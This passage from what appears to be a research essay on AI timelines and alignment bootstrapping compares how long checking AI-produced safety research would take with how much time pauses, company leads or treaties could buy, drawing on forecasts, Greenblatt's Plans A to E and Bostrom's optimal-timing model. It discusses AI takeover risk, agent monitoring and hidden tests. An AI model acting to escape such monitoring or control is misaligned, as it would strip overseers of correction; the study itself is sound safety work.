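| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages where people still do the work, such as review and release. They estimate that AI output and human effort substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25, where 1 would mean that a shortage of one is fairly easy to make up with the other. A simplified version of their model, with one human stage and an invented equal weight on each input, shows how severe that is. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted work and H the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 before AI. Then

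finished output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Raising X to 2.8 raises finished output to 1.24, and raising X without limit raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both X and H doubles output. Once AI has multiplied the early work a few times, nearly all the remaining gain comes from automating the later stages or adding people to them. The company that He and colleagues studied eased the same bottleneck by having people review less of its code.

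Part of the gap has other explanations. A release can contain more changes than it used to, so counting releases may understate progress. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't say whether the extra apps were poor or people were slow to find them. A laboratory with many unused alignment results would face the same ambiguity. It would learn more from counting the methods that reached a production model than from counting experiments.

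### A checklist with dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though by the loosest definition the human-level period may already have begun. By johnswentworth's cautious figure of eighteen months, a laboratory had to start by September 2026 to be ready for that date, so one starting now is already late. By his six-month figure, it could start as late as September 2027.

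In a reply to his post, ryan_b warns against starting work just because a planned date has arrived, and recommends checking whether the developments behind the forecast are on track. A laboratory could move all the dates below earlier if its agents begin to finish most day-long tasks without help. In October, OpenAI's agents finished such tasks without help 35% of the time.

1. January 2027: log all computing power by type of work, and publish the first split between capabilities, safety and customers.
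2. March 2027: promise safety a share of current computing power, quarter by quarter, with the capability level at which the share rises and the name of whoever may grant exceptions. Reserve the chips.
3. March 2027: start taking the best existing alignment method all the way into a production model, and record how many days each stage takes.
4. June 2027: set access levels for agents and run the monitoring on present models, with enough staff for the cases it passes to people and enough chips for the overhead.
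5. September 2027: finish the trial begun in March. If it took longer than six months, work on the slowest stage.
6. October 2027: complete test environments for every known alignment failure, each with a hidden test that the agents never see.
7. December 2027: write the approval criteria, name the people who decide and their deputies, and give them a week to answer. By then every alignment researcher should have directed a team of agents for several days at a time.
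8. January 2028: have the best available agents propose a method, then check it, approve it and train it into a candidate model under the planned split of chips. Use the time that people spent on checking and adoption as C when deciding how long a pause the company needs.

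## How much time there may be, and what could add to it

Once a company knows how long checking and adoption take, it still needs the human-level period to last that long. AI would spend a while in the human range even if every developer built as fast as it could. A company that slowed down alone might add a few months, while governments acting together might add decades.

### If nobody slows down

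In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how long the free part might last. He counts from when AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, even if a different system leads in each field. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

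His main reason is that in many fields AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and the step from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, programs needed only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. AI that helps build its successors could make the step even quicker. But the step could take longer, because developers have less training data above the human level than within it and may run short of chips. AI abilities are also uneven. A system might beat experts at most of a problem, then get distracted and forget what the problem was. Alexander thinks true genius needs a large bundle of skills without such gaps.

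He also gives odds for other end points, all measured from the same start.

| Time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
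| people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |

None of these rows matches the human-level period exactly. AI companies have made machine-learning research one of their main training goals, so AI may take over alignment research before it can do most office jobs, which would make the period longer than the one in the first row. People may also lose the ability to supervise an AI long before it surpasses every genius, which would make the period shorter. Alexander admits that the third row is a rough attempt to combine the others.

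The last row is about adoption, which he expects to be slow. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and regulation delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by about five years. His middle estimate is ten years for adoption and four for AI to pass the geniuses, so he expects that in most futures AI will become superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading. Slow adoption doesn't delay bootstrapping, which needs AI researchers only inside a few companies. But it could affect the politics, because the public and most officials may see little of human-level AI at work before the period ends.

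Alexander largely defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, and the project has since moved its dates a long way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) estimates when there will be an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's middle estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, whose later dates Alexander prefers, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

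In August the group explained a simple way to make such a forecast. Let u be the factor by which AI now speeds up programmers, U the factor at which AI can replace them, and D the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Then

months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These put the final speed-up about 21 months away, in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, reaching the final one would take 33 months. A speed-up of 1.2 is near the top of the range in a METR trial, though METR thinks the trial's estimate was too low.

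The same formula can be used to estimate the length of part of the human-level period. Going from a threefold speed-up in programming to a twentyfold one takes about 16 months if the doubling time is five months, and about 11 months if it is three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction. Both estimates are somewhat too long, because the roadmap's earliest starting point is a tripling of research labour as a whole, which comes later than a tripling of programming.

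The period after the automated coder is harder to forecast. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model in August because they had ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI model with each batch of improvements, and the correction made very fast progress less likely. Halstead worried that the forecasting model also leaves out other steps that must happen in sequence, so he set a minimum of six months for a quarter of his simulated futures. He also capped most of the futures at two, five or ten years, because AI will eventually speed up chipmaking too.

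Three months later METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. The blogger thezvi quotes the new figures in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland's middle estimate for a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The project's forecasters put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

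These two milestones roughly mark the start and end of the later part of the human-level period. No company was known to have a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026, so if top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, the milestones can be at most about thirteen months apart. The gap could also be that short if both arrive later, so the forecasters put the chance of this at 35% to 65% or more. Alexander put the chance of less than a year at 25%, but he was measuring to a later end point.

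thezvi thinks the shift is in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The size of the revision is itself a reason for caution. In August the group wrote that its dates had hardly changed, and that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In November it concluded that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a chance of about 4%.

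### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain, like that from giving every researcher a good assistant, or the start of a loop in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. Such a loop could end the human-level period within months.

The growth formula from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows what the loop depends on. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S, the number of researchers, grows in proportion to A, the level of the software. The formula then becomes

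growth rate of software = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of software efficiency, A, multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the easy improvements are gone. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if β is larger, even though AI does all the work. The next table shows how long ten doublings take, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, assuming for illustration that the first takes three months.

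| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 14 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 22 months |
| 0 | the same | 30 months |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 42 months |

A small change in either exponent therefore determines whether the loop speeds up or dies out, and shifts the result by a year or more. Alexander calls this one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast, and doubts that anyone knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than chips for it to use.

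METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from scaling up training compute faster. It also found that AI's contribution had grown over time, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. But people still direct the research, and most of the gain comes from their use of AI as an assistant, whereas the table assumes that AI does all the research.

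Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is important because a self-improvement loop depends most on having no bottlenecks.

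Readers of the same report draw very different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she wants far more and better evidence. A sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both and adds that even most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. A developer planning for the human-level period should probably treat a length of under a year as about as likely as not, and several years as a real possibility.

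### Greenblatt's plans

The time that slowing down could add depends mostly on who is willing to slow down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possibilities by political will and added a Plan E for the case where there is almost none.

- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation. It provides about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability.
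- **Plan B** needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years, which developers spend on preventing misalignment.
- **Plan C** relies on the leading company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months on the work and then hands over to AI quickly, and perhaps untidily.
- **Plan D** leaves a small team inside a company that isn't trying very hard. The team has little computing power, and has to get what safety research it can out of the AI while it prepares for a handoff that might be safe.
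- **Plan E** has hardly any dedicated effort, so the most useful thing to do is to create the political will for one of the others.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and the extra years can't explain all of the 68-percentage-point difference, because a world that can agree on Plan A would also spend more on safety and watch its AI more closely. He nevertheless recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

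The later roadmap widens Plan C's range to between one and twelve months. A company that leads by four months and saves one of those months for the period after the handoff can pause for three, while a one-month lead allows almost no pause.

### How large the leads are

Lifland and colleagues compared the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a gap of about four months. They think the true gap is larger. If it were only four months, some Chinese company should have had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview by August 2026, and they doubt that any did. The public scores also leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic alone had three of those by October. The four-month figure doesn't cover American rivals, which also matter to a company that slows down by itself.

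A lead measured in months can grow or shrink when AI progress speeds up. The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so a four-month lead is about five points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year for both the leader and a rival, the rival needs only two months to cover those five points, so the lead halves although the difference between their models is the same. If only the leader speeds up, the gap widens by 7.5 points in half a year, to 12.5 points, which the rival would need ten months to cover at its old speed. Whether a general acceleration lengthens or shortens the pause the leader could take therefore depends on whether rivals can copy what causes it. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions.

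Theft could erase a lead much faster, because a rival that steals the leader's newest model doesn't need months to catch up. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve the security rating *AI 2027* gave its leading company by that point, because neither could yet protect itself against AI agents. A company with poor security may be safest assuming that its lead is close to zero.

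### Using AI to buy time

The leader can try to gain more time than its initial lead provides. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, lists work that AI could do during the human-level period to make that period last longer. AI could demonstrate the risks to governments to make them more willing to slow down. It could also make an agreement easier to verify by designing tamper-resistant hardware, searching for secret projects, or inspecting a rival's computers and reporting only whether the rival has kept the agreement.

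Much of this is easier to check than alignment research. People can test a verification method by having one team try to cheat it and another try to catch them, as computer security teams already do. Human-level AI may therefore be able to gain time even before it can reliably do alignment research. The work still diverts people and chips from alignment, and it helps only if governments act on it within the same few months.

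The roadmap also considers a company that stops scaling and lets rivals overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety, pass its methods to whoever ends up building the stronger AI, and send governments a costly signal that it is sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen think companies are quite unlikely to do this, because chief executives push to stay ahead, and rivals might not use the methods properly. The company would have unlimited time for safety work, but the world would gain no time unless other companies also stopped.

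Longer periods make other exits possible, such as whole brain emulation, which copies a human brain into software so that human-like minds can work at AI speed and check what AI produces. With very low confidence, the roadmap estimates that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, with an effort that might cost trillions of dollars. It would fit under Plan A, but would be very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

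### Ten years by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes Greenblatt's most ambitious case year by year. In that case, a treaty similar to an arms-control deal would slow the race but let research on aligning and controlling AI continue. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. He recalls that Kokotajlo hoped people would treat the plan as a minimum standard and ask whether any politician's AI proposal is at least as good.

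Under the deal, developers reach superintelligence in about ten years. In the first five, they raise AI to top-expert-dominating level, continuing only while they have strong evidence that the next step is safe. They then stay at that level until they are very confident about alignment, which takes another five years in the scenario. The second five years are the main gain for alignment bootstrapping, because AI able to do all the research would be available for years instead of a few months.

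Research could speed up during those years. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode about the plan, AI is like a human worker but cheaper and faster, and the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. If that rate held for five years, there would be between 32 and about 1,000 times as many of them. With the λ of 0.5 from the earlier examples, research would go about 6 to 32 times faster at the end than at the start, unless it hit the coordination ceiling that Trammell describes. The scenario also has output growing by about 85% in a year by 2032 or 2033, so the period would hardly feel like a slowdown.

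Verification looks affordable, at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, and a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Politics is the larger obstacle, and the scenario's creators put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if that happened, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

One critic argued that limits on data centres miss the real danger, which is that researchers who keep talking and publishing freely may find a learning method so efficient that superhuman AI runs on modest hardware, leaving the treaty unable to control anything. Other readers replied that most progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, and that Plan A does try to slow that progress. Kokotajlo was willing to consider restricting the exchange of ideas, but worried that this would make it harder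 for the public to judge the risks. A related proposal reverses the plan's emphasis by letting algorithms improve and restricting chips severely. Its supporter thought this alone could add 15 to 30 years.

### A halt

The AI Futures Project also sketched a "Plan S", in which developers stop raising capabilities for at least three to five years. They would then scale to top-expert level and on to superintelligence, much more slowly than in Plan A. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further because it has no fixed length. It would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors. People would keep access to today's safe AI applications.

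Plan A lengthens the human-level period itself, so AI does most of the research during the extra years. A halt at present capabilities adds years before that period starts, or in its earliest part, when people still do most of the thinking, so its value depends on how much of the remaining work people can do. Soares thought that even 25 years might be too few for the long theoretical parts of the work. On his view, a halt of three to five years would help only a little, and a treaty without an end date would help much more.

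Lifland prefers Plan A, mainly because he doubts that any agreement will last. He puts the risk that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35% to 40%, with the two about equally likely, and says the error bars are wide. If the risk is constant, that is about 8% to 10% a year. A ten-year deal would then have a 36% to 42% chance of lasting to the end, and would hold for six to seven years on average.

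Lifland prefers Plan A to a halt because the deal might collapse. Suppose that safety research runs at twice the human pace under a halt, and averages four times the human pace under Plan A because the AI keeps getting better. If the deal collapses after three years, the halt has produced six years' worth of research at the human pace and Plan A twelve. Lifland also guesses that a halt is more likely to collapse, since better AI could supply the technology that keeps a deal stable. He isn't sure, because faster progress could also destabilize the deal. If the risk of collapse were very low, he would rate the two plans about equal and perhaps prefer the halt. Even then he would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangers throughout.

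His opponents dispute the figure of four. One of them argues that the skills today's AI has, or is on track to get, are not what limits the best alignment research, so better AI would hardly speed up the part that matters. On that view, both plans produce about three years' worth of the important research in three years, and Plan A leaves the world with much stronger AI and far more chips when the deal breaks down. Another objection is that Plan A is harder to carry out competently, because "Don't train new AI" is a simple rule, whereas Plan A requires officials to keep judging, year after year and across many companies, whether the next model is safe. Lifland accepts that a halt is harder to get wrong at first. He replies that anyone who wants to resume scaling eventually has to make the same judgements, though with more time to prepare.

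People also disagree about what to do with a long halt. One reader wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, arguing that a smarter population would handle the whole problem better. Kokotajlo thought it almost impossible to do this for most people in less than about thirty years. Any halt would first need an agreement. Alexander gives a 15% chance that, if the US decided today that it wanted a pause, it and China would reach a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. China is behind, so almost anything that gives it more time is in its interest, and its leaders have spoken about the risks. But it has a reputation in Washington for never agreeing to anything.

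### What companies and governments have done so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a similar appeal in November in a personal capacity. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

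Christiano's advice seems to conflict with the roadmap's, but the roadmap is about one company with a fixed lead. It has that company save most of its lead until AI can do all the research, when a month of pause gets more of it done. If every leading developer slows down together, none of them uses up its lead, and slowing down now doesn't reduce how much they can slow down later. Christiano also argues that an industry that has never slowed down may be unable to do it for the first time in an emergency.

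The actual pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training in August for weeks rather than months, less time than even a four-month lead over Chinese companies would have allowed. Amodei's essay didn't stop Anthropic's own work either. METR lists an Anthropic model that finished training in September or October, around the time of the essay or soon after.

Developers could also lengthen the period by slowing down without stopping. Suppose the human-level period would last eight months at Anthropic's present pace. If Anthropic and its rivals returned to their pace before October 2025, it would last about fifteen months. The seven extra months would be close to the top of the range in Greenblatt's Plan C.

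## Comparing the time needed with the time available

The formula W / s + C gives only a first idea of the time needed, because people can check results while the AI keeps working, or hold back each stage of research until they have checked the one before. If checking runs alongside the research, then

time needed = adoption + the longer of serial time and checking time

where serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another. If every stage has to wait for its check, then

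time needed = adoption + serial time + checking time

### An illustrative total

Suppose adoption takes three months, half of johnswentworth's optimistic figure, and serial thinking takes six months. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person could finish a 25-year line of thought in those six months if it didn't have to wait for experiments. Checking takes 30 months if 25 years of work remain and people can check it ten times as fast as they could do it.

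The developer then needs 33 months if checking runs alongside the research and 39 if each stage waits for the previous one to be checked. The actual time probably falls between the two, since people can do some of the checks during the research but not all. If people trust the AI instead of checking each result, the total drops to nine months, not counting the time needed to find out whether the AI is trustworthy.

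The next table sets these totals against the time that slowing down could provide in Greenblatt's plans.

| Time gained by slowing down | Checks alongside research (33 months) | Checks between stages (39 months) | No check of each result (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 months (one company's lead) | too short | too short | enough only at the very top |
| 1 to 3 years (a lead secured by the US government) | enough from 2 years 9 months | too short | enough |
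| 10 years (international agreement) | enough | enough | enough |

This comparison slightly understates the time available, because a developer also has the part of the human-level period that would have happened anyway. If that part lasts eight months, a company with a three-year lead has 44 months, which is now enough for even the slowest case. A company with a nine-month lead has 17 months, which is still only about half of the 33 needed, and it must keep some of its lead for the period after handoff.

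A leader may be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses and rival developers, a leader can pause alone for 12 months before a rival six months behind overtakes it. Doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes that figure. The 12-month result is close to an assumption of the model, which starts from the estimate that such a rival would need a year to catch up. Even a full year covers only the nine-month total.

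### The input that matters most

With these inputs, checking time affects the total far more than any other input. Halving it saves 15 months, while halving adoption time saves six weeks. Halving serial time saves three months if the stages wait for their checks and nothing if they don't. Checking time is also the most uncertain input, because the earlier estimates range from three months to twelve and a half years.

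| Change to the inputs | Checks alongside | Checks between stages | No check of each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 months | 39 months | 9 months |
| adoption takes 6 months | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| people can check at 100 times the human pace | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 125 years of work remain | 153 | 159 | 9 |
| experiments take up a tenth of the 25-year line of thought | 38 | 68 | 38 |

The last row shows that checking stops being the main problem if a tenth of those 25 years is spent waiting for experiments. Serial time then rises from six months to about 35 months, and a developer that gives up checking altogether still needs more than three years. The nine-month plan therefore depends on the AI being trustworthy and the longest piece of research being nearly all thinking.

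Developers can check up to a fifth of the AI's output without adding calendar time, if reviewers work alongside the AI. Checking a fifth takes them six months, the same as the serial time, so the total stays at nine months.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the time needed from how fast safety research reduces risk. Its example covers the period from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Without any protection, the final model would carry a monthly risk of catastrophe about 57 times what a regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all the company's chips on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months available, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

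The plan fits with time to spare, but the 2.9-month halving time comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it. If each halving took more than about five months, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The real limit is shorter than five months, because the company also needs chips to build the model.

Gan assumes that a company's chips double every six months. A company that starts a year late can therefore repeat its original development path with an eighth of its chips, instead of the half it would have used without the delay. It can spend the first year entirely on safety, then reach every milestone a year late while the rest of its chips keep working on safety or serve customers. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

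### Bostrom's case for a short wait

A developer with more time than it needs still has to decide when to stop. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people should delay launching very capable AI so that safety research can make it less dangerous. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. His earlier work, by contrast, did much to make the possible lives of future generations central to the debate about extinction.

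On this view, waiting has a large downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and aligned superintelligence might be able to cure disease and aging. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Rodriguez and Cox do compare Plan A to Russian roulette, but argue that every alternative is worse.

His simplest calculation has no waiting in it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If aligned superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy as long as

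(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The same arithmetic would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years, since the average is the same. Many people who might take a gamble for themselves would reject that trade.

Waiting enters the model through two rates. About 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by some percentage each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many combinations. These are the best waits when the risk starts at 50%:

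| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | about 1 year |

Both very slow and very fast progress therefore favour an early launch. At a 50% risk, waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about 1.25 percentage points, because 2.5% of people die and half of them would otherwise have lived to benefit. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 49.5%, and this half-point gain is smaller than the loss from deaths. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, it is down to about 1% after 20 months, and waiting longer gains little. Long waits make sense only at intermediate speeds, when progress is fast enough to outweigh the deaths but too slow to remove most of the risk soon.

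The best wait also depends on the starting risk. At 5%, the best wait is zero for yearly cuts of up to 10%, and about seven months for a yearly cut of 50%.

### How long to pause once the capability exists

Bostrom's more detailed model is closer to alignment bootstrapping. It includes a period before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he leaves loosely defined) and a possible pause between when developers could launch it and when they do. Safety research speeds up at the start of the pause because researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. It slows later as they run out of easier problems.

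In one scenario AGI is available immediately. Research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The best pause is:

- none if the risk starts at 1%
- 3.6 months if it starts at 5%
- 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%
- 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more

These pauses end exactly when research slows down. With a 50% starting risk, launching after 1.3 years still carries a risk of about 26%. Bostrom's eight scenarios differ in how soon AGI arrives and how fast research goes. For the same starting risk, the best pauses range from 3.6 months to 4.1 years, and six fall between 11 months and 1.3 years.

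A pause of 1.3 years, or about 16 months, is long enough for the nine-month total but too short for the 33-month one. But Bostrom assumes that the most valuable safety gains come within a few months. If people need 30 months to check the research, much of the gain arrives later and the best pause is probably longer than 1.3 years. His schedule would suit a developer whose AI quickly produces results that are easy to check.

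He also lets developers test the system as they go. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Such a test catches very risky systems but barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% one. Developers launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than fixing a date in advance. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk.

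Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In one scenario where AGI is ten years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best policy in the model is to build it at once if possible and launch after a 1.3-year pause, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This result assumes that researchers learn much faster once they have the real system, and it depends on the value assigned in the model to saving people who would otherwise die in those years.

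He adds that the advice doesn't support any particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. It may push development into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium or a treaty can last longer, but might also become permanent.

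### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the criticism is about whose interests count. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the first objection, which a later reply credits to the researcher Jan Kulveit, was that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral view, so its implications are worth working out.

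Another critic thought that the choice of moral view determines the answer. If people should gamble almost anything on immortality for those now living, and only AI can provide it, then they should gamble on AI, and no tables are needed to show this. Bostrom answered that governments already spend much more on current citizens than on future generations. The critic accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

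The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes similar complaints in *Full speed ahead!* and also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He also worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusions literally, despite any qualifications.

One commenter pointed out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and that Bostrom treats this only as a variation on the main model. If death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the scenario above, with a 50% starting risk, would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. It would rise to almost 15 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Another commenter objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few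 powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such outcomes would give the risk more weight and lengthen the best pause.

Giving weight to future generations has an even stronger effect. The deaths of people alive today then become a small part of the total, and the main drawback of waiting is that people may lose the chance to do the work at all, for example if a treaty collapses.

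### A simple rule for ending a pause

That cost can replace the death rate in a simple version of the calculation. Let P be the chance of failure if developers went ahead today, k the yearly rate at which research shrinks it, and h the yearly rate at which pauses collapse. Count a collapse as a failure. A short extra wait then gains k × P, because research lowers the risk, and loses h × (1 − P), because a collapse would destroy whatever chance of success there was. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when

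P / (1 − P) = h / k

Bostrom's rule is nearly the same but uses the death rate in place of h. He credits a similar condition to a 2021 model by Binder. The example below starts P at 50% and sets h at 9.4% a year, based on Lifland's estimate that an international deal has a 35% to 40% chance of failing within five years.

| Research halves the risk every | Best wait | Risk at the end of the wait | Overall chance of success |
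|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 years | 3% | 88% |
| 1 year | 2.1 years | 12% | 73% |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 29% | 57% |
| 10 years | none | 50% | 50% |

The halving times in this illustration are invented. As in Bostrom's result, the best wait is longest when research is neither very fast nor very slow, and it never exceeds about two and a half years. If the risk takes more than about seven years to halve, it is best not to wait at all.

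If the risk halves every three months, waiting a year raises the overall chance of success from 50% to 88%. If it halves every three years, even waiting the best length of time adds only seven percentage points, so a developer that misjudges the date loses little.

### Changing the assumptions

Counting every collapse as a failure is too pessimistic, because developers would race ahead after a deal broke down and some of those races would end well. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's example puts the risk of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff at 75%, so one alternative is to treat a collapse as a 75% chance of failure. Gan also distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model, which a pause removes, from the risk of using the present model, which continues every month of the pause. For this second risk, the table adds a constant 1% a month, the level that the AI Futures Project gives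 as an example of a legal limit.

| Assumption changed | Halving every 3 months | Every year | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 years | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| a collapse leads to failure 75% of the time | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| the present model adds a risk of 1% a month | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| deaths of people now alive also count | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| the risk starts at 20% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

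If research is fast, the best wait varies only from about eight to thirteen months in the first column. If research is slow, it ranges from zero to more than three and a half years, depending mainly on what a collapse would lead to. The figure of 1% a month is probably too high for the later part of a pause, because successful safety research would also make the present model safer.

When the risk halves every year, adding Bostrom's 2.5% death rate shortens the wait by only a few months, because that rate is small compared with the 9.4% chance of losing the deal. The moral disagreement over whether to count deaths during the pause therefore matters less when pauses are fragile. If the deal had only a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year, and the risk still halved every year, someone who ignored those deaths would wait about six years, while someone who counted them would wait less than four.

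The rule also assumes that a collapse is equally likely every month. This may be reasonable for a treaty, but a company's lead runs out at a roughly predictable time. Until then, the company loses little by using the time for safety, apart from sales and any months of its lead that it wants to keep for after the handoff. Its best policy is usually to delay the handoff until its lead has almost run out, so the 9.4% rate has little bearing on a company that pauses alone.

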